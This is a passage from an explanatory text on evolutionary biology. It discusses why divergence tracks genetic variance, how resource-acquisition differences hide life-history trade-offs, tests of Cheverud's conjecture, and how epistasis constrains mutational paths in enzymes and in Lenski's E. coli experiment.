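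Tsuboi, Sztepanacz and colleagues (2024), in *The paradox of predictability provides a bridge between micro- and macroevolution*, examined 25 time series of living and fossil populations, using observed rather than genetic variance. In all 25, populations changed more in directions with more variance. Only five of the slopes were individually significant, but it is very unlikely that all 25 would be positive by chance. They found no sign that the relationship weakens over time, whereas Schluter's data hinted that it does, and Holstad's showed a weaker relationship for species than for populations. Any weakening is evidently slow. Schluter (2024), reviewing such work, calls the prediction of divergence from genetic variation surprisingly successful. However, the evidence comes mainly from sizes and shapes, so behaviour may not follow the same pattern.

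### Why the result is a paradox

Tsuboi and colleagues call these findings the paradox of predictability. The invented birds had very little variation across g_max, but they would still have evolved nearly all the way to a fixed optimum within 2,000 generations. Real populations usually have enough variation to get there much sooner. Holstad and colleagues calculate that a trait with moderate evolvability, under moderate selection, needs 29 generations to change by 5%, the median divergence in their fossils. The median gap between their fossil samples was 35,115 years.

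*Evolvability and constraint in the evolution of three‐dimensional flower morphology* estimates that an average combination of three flower measurements could double in about 27 generations if selection on it were as strong as selection on fitness itself. Populations of *Dalechampia*, a genus of flowering vines, have diverged most in directions of high evolvability. *Genetic constraints predict evolutionary divergence in Dalechampia blossoms* notes that selection could produce differences as large as those between the populations in a few generations, although the populations have probably been separate for hundreds of thousands of years.

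With abundant genetic variation, each population should have reached its optimum long ago, and its position should then no longer depend on G. Any explanation has to account for both the slow rate of divergence and its close match with genetic variation.

### Drift

Genetic drift is the simplest candidate explanation. Without selection, drift makes species diverge in proportion to the variation they have, which gives an exponent of 1. It also makes close relatives resemble each other, as closely related flies do in their wings. But drift would have made fly wings diverge more than 10,000 times faster than they did. Differences due to drift should also keep accumulating over time, and the differences in Holstad's fossils don't. Drift alone therefore can't explain the pattern, though it may contribute to other explanations.

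### Hidden costs

The alleles that produce unusual wings may also have harmful effects that nobody measured, as Bolstad and colleagues suspected when the vein slopes of their flies returned to normal. Much of the measured variation would then be useless for evolution, which could explain the slow rate. It would explain the exponent too only if the useless share were about the same for every wing shape, which Houle and colleagues consider implausible.

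They tested part of the idea by calculating conditional evolvability, which assumes that selection holds every other measured aspect of the wing constant. This reduced the available variation by a factor of about ten, far too little to explain the slow rate of evolution. Holstad and colleagues did a similar calculation for 25 G matrices from animals, holding only body size constant, and found a 43% reduction. Harmful effects on unmeasured traits could be a larger constraint, but detecting them requires an experiment.

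In *Apparent stabilizing selection explains micro- and macroevolution of Drosophila wings*, Brändén and De Lisle (2026) put each fly in a vial with a mate and a brown-eyed rival of its own sex. They removed the adults two days later and used the offspring's eye colour to tell which competitor had produced them. They had complete records for 1,806 flies. Flies with unusual wing shapes left fewer offspring, and this selection was about ten times stronger in males than in females.

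They think that selection acted on side effects of the alleles rather than on the wings themselves. The flies had lived in the laboratory for more than 500 generations, in vials where flying well hardly matters. In addition, 29 flies without the usual cross-veins showed no detectable loss of fitness, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a large loss. Rohner and Berger had found no such selection in 71 genetic lines of *S. punctum*. Brändén and De Lisle point out that their analysis covered only female fitness.

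To connect selection against odd wings with 40 million years of slow divergence, Brändén and De Lisle modelled lineages that drift apart while selection pulls each one back towards a single best shape. The model matches the real variance among species if the effective population size is about 140, compared with nearly 20 million if there is no selection. Some estimates for *D. melanogaster* exceed a million. Brändén and De Lisle acknowledge that lineages in the model lose half of any deviation from the best shape in about 4,000 generations, or some 400 years, so the model can't explain why close relatives still have similar wings after millions of years.

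Another weakness of their formula is that it assumes selection pulls every aspect of shape back at the same rate, whereas Lande's equation implies a faster return in directions with more genetic variance. Drift is stronger in those directions by the same factor, so the two effects cancel. If stabilizing selection were equally strong in every direction, species should therefore differ by the same amount in all of them, but Houle and colleagues found that they don't. The experiment thus supports the existence of hidden costs more strongly than the model supports the claim that those costs explain the pattern.

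*Persistent selection on size explains micro- and macroevolutionary alignments in fly wings* proposes that selection on size alone would also hold back the evolution of shape, because the same mutations affect both. But in the vial experiment, selection against unusual shapes remained after Brändén and De Lisle accounted for wing size, so size is probably not the only reason for that selection.

### Selection that shaped the variation

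The match could also arise without genetic variation constraining divergence. Open-water sticklebacks eat plankton, for which many long gill rakers and a narrow mouth work best, while bottom-feeders do better with the opposite combination. Schluter pointed out that selection for both combinations within one lake could have created the genetic correlation between these traits and later driven the species apart. G would then predict the direction of divergence because the same selection shaped both.

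As a partial test, he cited a study of the amphipod *Gammarus minus*, a small crustacean. Genetic correlations between eyes and antennae were stronger in two cave populations, where selection favours small eyes and large antennae, than in two spring populations. Nobody had shown that this change in the correlations was adaptive.

For this explanation to hold in fly wings, selection would have had to change the effects of new mutations, because M matches the divergence as closely as G does. Some models allow this and others predict the opposite. Holstad and colleagues reject the explanation as a general one. Stabilizing selection reduces genetic variance more than environmental variance, so traits under weak selection should have both high heritability and high divergence. But heritability did not predict divergence in their data. They also calculate that the strength of selection would have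 to vary at least ten-thousandfold between traits. In the vial experiment, selection was strongest on the most variable aspects of wing shape, where this explanation requires it to be weakest.

### Moving optima and multiple peaks

Holstad and colleagues propose that optima fluctuate quickly within limits, so that traits with little variation never catch up before the optimum moves again. The expected variance of a trait's average is then

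D = V r / (r + a)

where V is the variance of the optimum's position, r is the fraction of the remaining gap that the population closes each generation, and a is the fraction of the optimum's own deviation that disappears each generation.

For the invented birds, r is 0.038 along g_max and 0.002 across it. If a is 0.1, the optimum's position is mostly unrelated to where it was a few dozen generations earlier, and the population varies 14 times as much along g_max as across it. If a is 0.0001, the population tracks the optimum closely in both directions, and the difference is only 5%. Fast fluctuations therefore give an exponent near 1, even in populations with plenty of variation. Change also doesn't accumulate under fast fluctuations, because the optimum keeps returning to the same range.

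Fly wings don't fit the simplest version of this model. The family tree predicts 90% of the similarity between species' wings, but if every species' optimum fluctuated around the same point, close relatives would be no more alike than distant ones. To explain the wings, the centre of the fluctuations would also have to move slowly, and biologists have no agreed theory of how it should move.

Schluter also suggested that a population facing several fitness peaks may tend to climb the one closest to the direction of g_max. The bias toward g_max would then persist, because the population would stay on the peak it had reached.

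### What would separate the explanations

These explanations have different implications for a behavioural ecologist who ignores genetics, and different kinds of evidence could support each one:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | What it means for an optimality model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden costs | Alleles for unusual shapes lower fitness even where the shape has no use | The prediction is wrong unless the payoffs include the costs |
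| Selection shaped the variation | Mutations have different patterns of effects in species with long-standing differences in selection | The prediction is right, and G reflects the same selection |
| Moving optima | Long records show less variable traits trailing further behind a measured optimum | The prediction is right on average over a long period, but can be wrong at any one time |
| Multiple peaks | Populations in similar environments settle on different peaks, each near its own g_max | The model may identify the wrong peak |

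Long records are the hardest of these to obtain, because researchers have to estimate the optimum every generation or so. Measuring M in more species is slow but straightforward. Repeating the vial experiment outdoors would show whether selection against unusual wings results from laboratory conditions.

If the fluctuating model is right, past evolution is a poor guide to how species will respond to a warming climate. An optimum that fluctuates within limits returns to a population that lags behind it, but one that moves steadily away leaves the population permanently behind, as happened to the invented birds. Christophe Pélabon, one of Holstad's co-authors, says in Norwegian SciTech News' *Unlocking the secrets of evolution* (2024) that conditions are now changing quickly and mostly in one direction, and that it is uncertain how well species will keep up.

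## Why do observed correlations often hide genetic trade-offs?

Brändén and De Lisle found the disadvantage of an unusual fly wing by making flies compete for mates. Biologists who study wild animals usually have to look for disadvantages by comparing individuals. If birds that lay more eggs tend to die younger, laying eggs probably shortens a bird's life. But laying eggs often has a disadvantage even when the birds that lay the most live as long as the others, or longer.

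A trade-off exists when an increase in one trait that raises fitness reduces another. If genes control how an animal balances the two, the traits should have a negative genetic correlation. But the observed correlation also includes the effects of the environment, and a good territory or a mild winter helps an animal do better at both. The environmental correlation between fecundity and survival therefore tends to be positive, and when heritability is low, the observed correlation mostly reflects it.

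In the earlier example, where both heritabilities were 0.25, the observed correlation was +0.2 although the genetic correlation was −0.4. The same +0.2 could come from a genetic correlation of −1 with an environmental correlation of +0.6, or from a genetic correlation of +1 with an environmental correlation of about −0.07. So the observed correlation can't establish even the sign of the genetic correlation. If both heritabilities were 0.8, an observed correlation of +0.2 would restrict the genetic correlation to between 0 and 0.5.

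### How much an animal gets and how it divides it

In 2000, David Reznick and colleagues used houses and cars to explain why animals that reproduce more often can also survive better. People with bigger houses usually drive more expensive cars, although nobody can spend the same money on both. Suppose one family has $20,000 a year for housing and cars and spends $15,000 on its house, leaving $5,000 for cars. Another has $60,000 and spends $40,000 on its house, leaving $20,000 for cars. The second family spends more on both because it has more money.

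Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong had published the standard model of this effect in 1986. An animal acquires an amount A of some resource, such as energy from food. It puts a share B into reproduction and the rest into survival:

reproduction R = AB

survival S = A(1 − B)

For any one animal, the trade-off is strict, because each unit put into reproduction is unavailable for survival. A and B both vary among animals, with means μ_A and μ_B and variances σ_A² and σ_B². The model assumes that A and B are independent, so animals that get more food divide it the same way on average as those that get less.

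The covariance between R and S is the mean of their product minus the product of their means. Their product is A² × B(1 − B). Since A and B are independent, the mean of this product is the mean of A² times the mean of B(1 − B):

mean of RS = (μ_A² + σ_A²)[μ_B(1 − μ_B) − σ_B²]

The product of the two means is μ_A²μ_B(1 − μ_B). Subtracting it leaves

cov(R, S) = μ_B(1 − μ_B)σ_A² − σ_B²(μ_A² + σ_A²)

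The first term is positive and grows with the differences in how much animals acquire. The second is negative and comes from differences in how they divide it. Suppose that animals acquire 10 units on average and put half into reproduction, with a variance in B of 0.01:

| Variance in acquisition (σ_A²) | Covariance of R and S | Correlation of R and S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.76 | −0.60 |
| 4 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
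| 9 | +1.16 | +0.35 |

Every animal in all three populations faces the same trade-off, but a biologist would see it only in the first. The sign of the correlation changes when σ_A² is about 4.2. At that value, the standard deviation of A is about 20% of its mean, the same as for B, so in this example the negative correlation disappears when animals differ about as much in what they acquire as in how they divide it.

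A trade-off is easier to hide in animals that allocate little to reproduction. If the fraction allocated to reproduction, B, averages 0.1 and its standard deviation is still a fifth of its mean, a 7% spread in the amount of resource acquired, A, is enough to cancel the negative covariance. These animals put most of their resource into survival, so their survival depends almost entirely on how much they acquire.

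Burying beetles, which raise their larvae on the carcass of a small animal, fit the model well. *Effects of variation in resource acquisition during different stages of the life cycle* reports no relationship between the number and size of a female's offspring when the analysis ignored how much food she had acquired. When the analysis included food, females with more larvae had smaller ones. This trade-off appeared among females that bred on small carcasses but not among those on large ones, possibly because females with enough food have little need to trade number against size.

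### When the genes hide the trade-off too

Genes affect how well an animal finds, digests and uses its food, so differences in acquisition can hide a trade-off in the genetic correlation as well as the environmental one. If these differences came only from luck, they would affect only the environmental correlation, and a geneticist could expose the trade-off by comparing relatives.

In the model above, with A at 10 and B at 0.5, an allele that raises acquisition by 0.1 adds 0.05 to both reproduction and survival. An allele that raises the share allocated to reproduction by 0.005 adds 0.05 to reproduction and subtracts 0.05 from survival. At the same allele frequencies, these two kinds of locus contribute equal and opposite amounts to the genetic covariance. If 100 loci affect acquisition and 40 affect allocation, the genetic correlation is (100 − 40)/(100 + 40), or +0.43. If 40 affect acquisition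 and 100 affect allocation, it is −0.43.

If every animal had the alleles that improve both traits, variation would remain only at the loci where one trait gains at the other's expense. David Houle's 1991 model explains why selection need not produce this outcome. Mutation keeps producing alleles that impair acquisition, and selection takes time to remove them. If more genetic variants affect acquisition than allocation, the balance between mutation and selection is enough to produce a positive genetic correlation.

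Genetic correlations can also be positive when every animal acquires the same amount of resources. Suppose each has ten units to divide among fat, eggs and growth. Some genotypes put six into fat and two each into eggs and growth, while the rest put two into fat and four each into eggs and growth. Eggs and growth compete for the same ten units, yet the genotypes that lay more eggs also grow faster. A researcher who did not measure fat would see no evidence of this competition.

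A positive genetic correlation between fecundity and survival still helps predict the response to selection. Selection for more eggs would also raise survival while variation in resource acquisition lasted. An optimality model instead requires the effect of laying another egg on the same bird's survival.

### What exposes the cost

Biologists can measure that effect by changing how much work an animal does. In birds, they move chicks between nests soon after hatching and choose at random which parents get extra chicks, so good foragers are no more likely than poor ones to have larger broods.

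Winder, Simons and Burke (2025), in *No evidence for a trade-off between reproduction and survival in a meta-analysis*, combined 58 estimates from such experiments with 20 from studies of natural differences in clutch size. In the experiments, each added chick lowered a parent's log odds of surviving the year by 0.05, which would reduce a 50% chance of survival to 48.7%. In the natural comparisons, each extra egg was associated with log odds 0.07 higher, equivalent to a rise from 50% to 51.9%.

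Neither the experimental nor the natural effect of clutch size is clearly different from zero, but they are clearly different from each other (p = 0.0007). When Winder and colleagues measured clutch size as a proportional increase, both effects were significant, at −0.27 in the experiments and +0.39 in the natural comparisons. The experiments thus reveal a cost that natural differences between birds hide.

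The invented figures for the great tit show why an optimality model needs the right one. In those figures, eight and nine eggs tie at 3.6 surviving chicks. Suppose now that a female who lays eight eggs every year has a 50% chance of surviving each year, and that each extra egg changes her log odds of survival by a fixed amount. A bird that survives each year with probability s breeds for 1/(1 − s) seasons on average. Multiplying this by the surviving chicks per season gives her lifetime total, and the best clutch is the one with the highest total:

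| Change in log odds per egg | Where the figure comes from | Best clutch |
|---|---|---|
| −0.14 | The largest cost within the experiments' 95% interval | 6 |
| −0.05 | The experiments' average | 8 |
| +0.07 | The average of the natural comparisons | 10 |

A biologist who treated the correlation seen in nature as the effect of laying more eggs would predict a clutch of ten eggs. If the birds laid eight, the biologist might suspect that genetic architecture was holding the population back. But the birds would be at their optimum, and the biologist's estimate of the payoffs would be wrong. A hidden trade-off can therefore make the phenotypic gambit appear to fail when it has succeeded.

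Winder and colleagues' title overstates their results. They conclude that the trade-off does exist within species, but argue that it is too weak to limit clutch size. In their projections for birds with a range of lifespans and clutch sizes, a parent that raised slightly more chicks than average generally gained a little fitness, but with the larger effect of −0.15 it lost fitness in almost every case. The projections also assume that lost survival matters more than other effects on the parent, such as surviving the winter exhausted and then laying fewer eggs.

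The natural comparison can also mislead. Birds may lay fewer eggs in their last year of life because they are already in decline, which would link small clutches with death even if all birds were equally good at finding food.

Chicks can also bear some of the burden of a larger brood. *Trade‐offs in avian parental care* (McKinnon, Lagisz and colleagues, 2026) combined 313 estimates from 62 brood-size experiments on 31 species. Parents worked harder for enlarged broods and less hard for reduced ones, but they changed their effort less after an enlargement than after a reduction of the same relative size. If parents hold back, the extra chicks may go hungry while the parents' survival hardly changes. McKinnon and colleagues also warn that moving chicks can change more than the parents' workload, such as the danger they perceive from predators.

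Studies that compared birds in the wild found that those giving more care to a first brood were no less likely to attempt a second. McKinnon and colleagues point out that better parents may do more of both, which could hide a trade-off between them. They cite an experiment in which female eastern bluebirds given extra food during the first brood were more likely to attempt another. This suggests that the energy spent on a first brood normally stops some females from trying again.

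#### Genetic evidence

These experiments don't show whether genes influence how animals settle a trade-off. Researchers can test this by selecting for one trait over several generations and measuring the other. If selection for larger clutches reduces survival, the genetic correlation is negative. Keeping all the animals in the same conditions removes differences in territory and weather, but genetic differences in acquisition still affect the result. In the example with 100 acquisition loci and 40 allocation loci, selection for reproduction alone would also raise survival.

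Alternatively, researchers can compare relatives. Lynch and Walsh (1998) describe how to estimate the genetic variances and covariances and subtract them from the observed totals, which leaves the environmental parts. They caution that the causes usually can't be separated completely. For example, chicks in one nest share both parents and food, so a simple comparison of siblings can't distinguish genetic from environmental effects.

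Genetic trade-offs are easier to detect when one gene has a large effect. Geneticists could see the trade-off between breeding success and survival in Soay rams by comparing animals with different versions of the horn gene, regardless of how their other genes affected their ability to find food.

Two traits in animals can also be positively correlated at one level and negatively correlated at another. Tuni, Han and Dingemanse (2018), in *Multiple biological mechanisms result in correlations between pre- and post-mating traits*, measured aggression, body mass and sperm number in male southern field crickets. They mated 47 males with two females each to produce families of full and half siblings, and tested each son four times, two days apart. The genetic correlations were positive, so families with more aggressive or heavier males also tended to produce more sperm.

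Across repeated tests of the same male, however, a rise in one trait went with a fall in others. Tuni and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in how a male uses his energy from day to day. The trade-off appeared even though the crickets had unlimited food. A biologist who tested each male once would have seen only a mixture of the two patterns.

### How common are trade-offs between survival and reproduction?

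Surveys of many species have mostly found positive correlations. Haave‐Audet, Besson and colleagues (2022), in *Differences in resource acquisition, not allocation, mediate the relationship between behaviour and fitness*, reviewed 760 estimates from 194 studies of animals that differed consistently in behaviour. Individuals that survived better also tended to reproduce more, as we would expect if they differed mainly in how many resources they acquired. The data didn't support one explanation for the differences in behaviour, that bold or aggressive individuals reproduce more and die sooner while cautious ones do the reverse.

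Those correlations were phenotypic, so they could have hidden genetic trade-offs. Chang, Moiron and colleagues (2023), in *What is the meta-analytic evidence for life-history trade-offs at the genetic level?*, therefore collected 1,356 genetic correlations from animal studies published since 1995. They expected survival to have negative genetic correlations with growth, body size, early maturity and fertility, because animals that grow and breed quickly should die young. They expected the other traits to be positively correlated with one another.

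| | Pairs that include survival | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic correlations | 543 | 813 |
| Studies | 58 | 108 |
| Species | 37 | 82 |
| Average (95% interval) | +0.19 (0.06 to 0.31) | +0.11 (−0.13 to 0.34) |

The averages are on a transformed scale, but values this small are almost the same as ordinary correlations. For survival and fertility, the pair closest to the great tit's problem, the average was +0.22. Chang and colleagues had predicted the opposite direction.

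Individual results varied widely. For pairs of traits that included survival, 95% of similar studies should find a correlation between about −0.76 and +0.88. Many populations probably do have negative genetic correlations between survival and other traits, although some of the spread must come from the difficulty of estimating genetic correlations.

We also can't infer from the average how often animals face trade-offs. Houle's model predicts positive genetic correlations even where every animal faces a strict trade-off. About nine in ten of the estimates involving survival came from laboratories, where animals usually have as much food as they want. Chang and colleagues also left out experiments on starved animals. Laboratory correlations tended to be more positive than field correlations, but there were too few field estimates for a reliable comparison. More than a quarter of the estimates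 came from one species of fruit fly.

The result weakens a common argument in behavioural ecology. Researchers often explain why both bold and shy individuals persist by assuming that genes for a fast pace of life also shorten lifespan. They need to show this in the species they study, because it is not the usual finding.

In some populations, the observed correlation does reveal the trade-off. Herdegen-Radwan and Raubic (2026), in *Age-related changes and selective disappearance shape variation in bold-shy continuum in guppies*, timed how quickly 399 captive fish left a dark refuge and recorded which ones were still alive at 15 to 16 months. Bolder fish were less likely to survive, and the genetic correlation between boldness and survival was also negative. Earlier work on the same captive population had found that bolder males had more reproductive success, so boldness seems to bring both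 a benefit and a cost. All the fish had the same regular meals, which may have kept the trade-off visible by limiting differences in acquisition. The size of the genetic correlation is uncertain because 399 fish is a small sample for estimating one.

### Is Cheverud's conjecture safe?

Cheverud's conjecture, that phenotypic correlations can stand in for genetic ones, should be least reliable where trade-offs are hidden. Cheverud (1988) wanted a way to study species that are hard to breed. He reasoned that researchers might draw evolutionary conclusions from phenotypes alone if the two kinds of correlation usually have similar sizes and patterns and heritability varies little between traits.

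Even when genetic and phenotypic correlations are similar, differences in heritability can make phenotypes a poor guide to evolution. In song sparrows, Schluter and Smith (1986) found that the two kinds of correlation were related, but heritabilities varied greatly between traits. They concluded that phenotypic measurements alone couldn't predict the response to selection. For example, if two traits each have a phenotypic variance of 1, heritabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, and a phenotypic and genetic correlation of 0.5, a selection gradient of 1 on each trait would increase the first by 0.72 and the second by 0.22. A researcher who assumed that both had the average heritability of 0.35 would predict an increase of 0.53 in each.

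#### Behaviour

Behavioural traits are a hard test of whether phenotypic correlations match genetic ones, because their heritability is usually about 0.3 or lower. Dochtermann (2011), in *Testing Cheverud's Conjecture for Behavioral Correlations and Behavioral Syndromes*, compared published estimates of both. Phenotypic correlations explained 75% of the variation in genetic correlations, and the two usually had the same sign. That relationship is strong, but it leaves room for large errors in particular cases. If genetic correlations varied across pairs of traits with a standard deviation of 0.4, a prediction from the phenotypic correlation would typically be off by about 0.2. Sampling error in the genetic estimates would account for part of that.

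The data covered only 13 species, and most of the animals were domestic or lived in laboratories. Uniform conditions there probably reduce the environmental correlations that make observed correlations misleading in the wild. Dalos et al. (2022) report that later reviews also found general agreement between correlations at different levels, but that the average observed correlation between behaviours was only about 0.19. With a heritability of 0.3, a correlation that weak is compatible with any genetic correlation. Good average agreement is therefore of little help to a researcher who has one pair of traits and no information about relatives.

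Brommer and Kluen ran the test on wild blue tits in Finland. They swapped chicks of the same age and weight between nests two days after the first eggs hatched, so that siblings grew up in different nests, alongside unrelated chicks. When the chicks were 16 days old, the researchers scored how much they struggled while being measured (aggression), how still they lay in the hand (docility) and how fast they breathed. They tested 2,896 chicks from 271 broods over three years.

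| Pair of traits | Phenotypic correlation | Genetic correlation (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Aggression and docility | −0.46 | −0.75 ± 0.12 |
| Aggression and breathing rate | −0.28 | −0.50 ± 0.15 |
| Breathing rate and docility | +0.37 | +0.43 ± 0.21 |

The genetic and phenotypic correlations have the same sign in all three pairs of traits, and the genetic correlations are stronger. Brommer and Kluen concluded that phenotypic correlations were a reasonable guide overall, because a joint test found no significant difference between the two (p = 0.16). The genetic and phenotypic correlations between aggression and docility did differ when that pair was tested alone (p = 0.043), but a result that close to the threshold is weak evidence when it is one of three tests.

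The genetic and observed correlations between aggression and docility could differ so much because both traits had low heritabilities, 0.285 for aggression and 0.159 for docility. At those heritabilities, the genetic correlation of −0.75 contributes only about −0.16 to the observed −0.46, and the rest comes from the environment. The conjecture worked in these chicks largely because genes and environment pushed the behaviours in the same direction. Brommer and Kluen suggest that all three behaviours may reflect a chick's physiological response to stress, and a stressful nest could well affect them through the same response.

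#### Colour and metabolism

Hadfield, Nutall and colleagues (2007), in *Testing the phenotypic gambit*, also swapped blue tit chicks between nests and measured four colour traits and two aspects of skeletal size. The shared nest environment produced positive correlations between every pair of traits, but some colour traits had negative genetic correlations with skeletal size.

Differences in food between nests would explain the positive correlations, since well-fed chicks can both grow larger and develop better colour. These differences would correspond to variation in acquisition in the van Noordwijk and de Jong model. Hadfield and colleagues concluded that researchers couldn't use phenotypic correlations in place of genetic ones for these traits, and they expect the same problem wherever trade-offs or strong parental effects exist. But the colour traits had little heritable variation, which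 makes their genetic correlations hard to estimate precisely.

An observed correlation can also have almost no genetic counterpart. *Evolutionary relationships between metabolism and behaviour require genetic correlations* describes a study of about 800 zebrafish from 36 families. Fish that used more energy at rest grew faster (a correlation of 0.31), reached higher swimming speeds (0.34) and moved more in an open tank (0.18). Much of this came from body size, and the first two correlations fell to about 0.1 after the researchers adjusted for mass.

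The study found very few genetic correlations between metabolism and the other traits, and energy use at rest had no significant heritability. Selection on resting energy use would therefore be unlikely to change the fish's behaviour, although a biologist using Cheverud's conjecture would expect a change. But all 36 families came from just 24 parents, so the study could easily have missed moderate genetic correlations.

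## Can the order of mutations cut a population off from a better form?

Most of the examples so far have given each allele a fixed effect, so an allele that adds an egg to the clutch does so whatever other alleles the bird carries. In real organisms, a mutation's effect often depends on which other mutations are already present, which geneticists call epistasis. New mutations usually spread one at a time, so a population may be unable to reach a better form that needs two of them if neither is useful alone.

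### Three kinds of epistasis

Take a haploid population in which every individual has genotype ab. Mutation A can occur at the first locus and mutation B at the second. The table gives invented fitnesses for the four possible genotypes:

| Epistasis | ab | Ab | aB | AB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Magnitude | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Sign | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Reciprocal sign | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

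With magnitude epistasis, each mutation is always beneficial, but the size of its benefit depends on whether the other is present. With sign epistasis, A is harmful on its own but beneficial once B has spread, so selection can reach AB only through aB. With reciprocal sign epistasis, each mutation is harmful without the other and beneficial with it. Both ab and AB are then peaks, fitter than every genotype one mutation away, and selection alone will keep the population at ab.

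Frank Poelwijk and colleagues proved in 2011 that a landscape can't have more than one peak without reciprocal sign epistasis somewhere in it. *Relation Between the Number of Peaks and the Number of Reciprocal Sign Epistatic Interactions* (Saona, Kondrashov and Khudiakova, 2022) explains the argument. Many chains of single mutations connect any two peaks, and the proof uses the chain whose least fit genotype is as fit as possible. The genotypes just before and just after that low point are both fitter than it, and they differ from each other at two loci, so exactly one other genotype lies halfway between them. If that genotype were fitter than the low point, the chain could go through it instead and avoid the low point, so it wouldn't have been the best chain. Both halfway genotypes must therefore be less fit than the two they connect, which is reciprocal sign epistasis.

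Saona and colleagues extended the proof to show that a landscape with ten peaks must contain at least nine such groups of four genotypes. They assumed two alleles at each locus and no ties in fitness between neighbouring genotypes.

The reverse doesn't hold, because a third locus can provide another path to the peak. Suppose that the genotypes with mutation C have fitnesses of 1.1 for abC, 1.2 for AbC, 1.3 for aBC and 1.4 for ABC, while those without C keep the values in the last row of the table. The population can gain C, then A, then B, and finally lose C, with its fitness rising at every step from 1.0 to 1.5. AB is the only peak, but a biologist who measured only the first two loci would report two peaks.

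Mutations can interact in this way even if their effects on the trait add up. In the invented figures for the great tit, seven eggs give 3.5 surviving chicks and eight give 3.6. Suppose a population lays seven eggs, mutation A adds four and mutation B removes three. A alone gives 11 eggs and 3.3 chicks, B alone gives four eggs and 2.6 chicks, and together they give eight eggs, the best clutch. *On the incongruence of genotype-phenotype and fitness landscapes* confirms that selection for an intermediate value of a trait can create reciprocal sign epistasis in fitness even when the trait has none.

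The stuck birds lose only a tenth of a chick, and they would escape if a mutation at any other locus added one egg. A trait that many genes affect should therefore seldom stay trapped for long. A trait that depends on a few sites in one protein has fewer mutations that could free it, and most of the experimental evidence comes from proteins.

### Five mutations in a bacterial enzyme

Many bacteria survive penicillin and related antibiotics by making β-lactamase, an enzyme that breaks the drug down. Five mutations in the gene for one version of this enzyme together raise resistance to the antibiotic cefotaxime by a factor of about 100,000. In *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*, Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006) asked how many of the 120 possible orders (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) selection could follow to assemble these mutations.

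They built all 32 combinations of the mutations, put each into *E. coli*, and measured the concentration of cefotaxime needed to stop the bacteria growing. Each mutation can occur on 16 backgrounds, since the other four may each be present or absent:

| Mutation | Backgrounds where it raises resistance | Where it lowers resistance | Where it has no clear effect | Average change in resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
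| G238S | 16 | 0 | 0 | × 1,000 |
| E104K | 15 | 1 | 0 | × 9.7 |
| A42G | 12 | 0 | 4 | × 5.9 |
| M182T | 8 | 3 | 5 | × 2.8 |
| g4205a | 8 | 2 | 6 | × 1.4 |

Of the five mutations, only G238S increases resistance regardless of which others are already present. In 102 of the 120 possible orders, at least one step fails to increase resistance, which leaves 18 orders open to selection.

The enzyme's chemistry explains some of these interactions. G238S makes the enzyme better at destroying cefotaxime, but also less stable and more likely to clump. M182T makes it more stable and slightly less active. M182T has no benefit on its own, but after G238S it raises the cefotaxime concentration needed to stop growth from 1.4 to 32 micrograms per millilitre. Each mutation changes several of the enzyme's properties, which is pleiotropy within a single protein.

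The 18 open orders differ greatly in probability. Weinreich and colleagues assumed that each beneficial mutation spreads through the whole population before the next one appears. In their measurements, only G238S and E104K raise resistance in the original gene. After G238S, three of the remaining mutations help. If E104K comes next, only A42G is beneficial, then only M182T, then only g4205a. If every available beneficial mutation is equally likely to spread, this order has a probability of ½ × ⅓, or about 17%. Swapping E104K and A42G gives the population three beneficial mutations at the third step instead of one, so that order is a third as likely.

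Under this assumption, half of all evolving populations would follow just four of the 18 orders. Under the more realistic assumption that mutations with larger benefits are more likely to spread, half would follow just two.

The bacteria can still reach the optimum. Every combination except the best has at least one mutation that improves it, so the landscape has a single peak, which a population can reach from any starting point. The order of mutations limits the paths to that peak, but the gambit concerns only where the population ends up.

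The probabilities were calculated from models, whereas resistance was measured directly. The calculations use resistance to one drug as the measure of fitness, although bacteria in hospitals are exposed to many drugs. They also leave out every other mutation and the genes that bacteria acquire from one another. Roy (2009), in *Probing Evolutionary Repeatability*, reanalysed data on cefotaxime resistance and found that allowing steps with no effect on resistance makes considerably more routes available.

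Other enzymes have lower peaks where a population can stop. *Fitness Trade-Offs in the Evolution of Dihydrofolate Reductase and Drug Resistance* describes simulations based on measurements of an enzyme in the malaria parasite. In 88% of runs, the parasite ended with a particular set of three resistance mutations, and in 5% with a set of five that was about as good. The remaining 7% ended with two mutations, which gave only the fifth-highest resistance. *High-Order Epistasis in Catalytic Power of Dihydrofolate Reductase* reports a landscape with many peaks for six mutations in the *E. coli* version of the same enzyme.

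### Citrate in Lenski's flasks

In 1988, Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of *E. coli* from the same strain. They have grown ever since in flasks with a little glucose and about 12 times as much citrate, which *E. coli* can't normally use as food when oxygen is present. None of the populations used it until about generation 31,500, when cells that could feed weakly on citrate appeared in one of them. By generation 33,000, their descendants had become much better at it, and the population had grown several times larger.

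Citrate use could have taken so long to evolve because it required a single very rare mutation, or because other mutations had to come first. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested the two explanations by rerunning evolution from frozen cells. Lenski's laboratory freezes a sample of every population every 500 generations, and these cells can be revived. If a single rare mutation was enough, revived cells from any generation should be equally likely to produce citrate users. If earlier mutations mattered, cells from later generations should be more likely to produce them.

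Blount's (2011) thesis, *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population of Escherichia coli*, reports no cells able to use citrate among 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain, or among 9 trillion descended from 60 clones from the first 15,000 generations. Clones from later generations produced them significantly more often, though still rarely. Sequencing showed that the key step was a duplication that placed a second copy of a citrate transporter gene beside a DNA switch active when oxygen is present.

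Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, then measured how this step would have affected fitness at other times. They inserted the switched-on transporter gene into the original strain and into evolved clones, and competed each altered strain against an unaltered copy. The gene raised fitness by a little over 2% in the cells where citrate use had evolved, and by about 1% in the original strain, which is close to the smallest difference the method can detect. It was harmful in nearly half of 23 clones from other points in the population's history, and lowered fitness by more than 20% in five of them.

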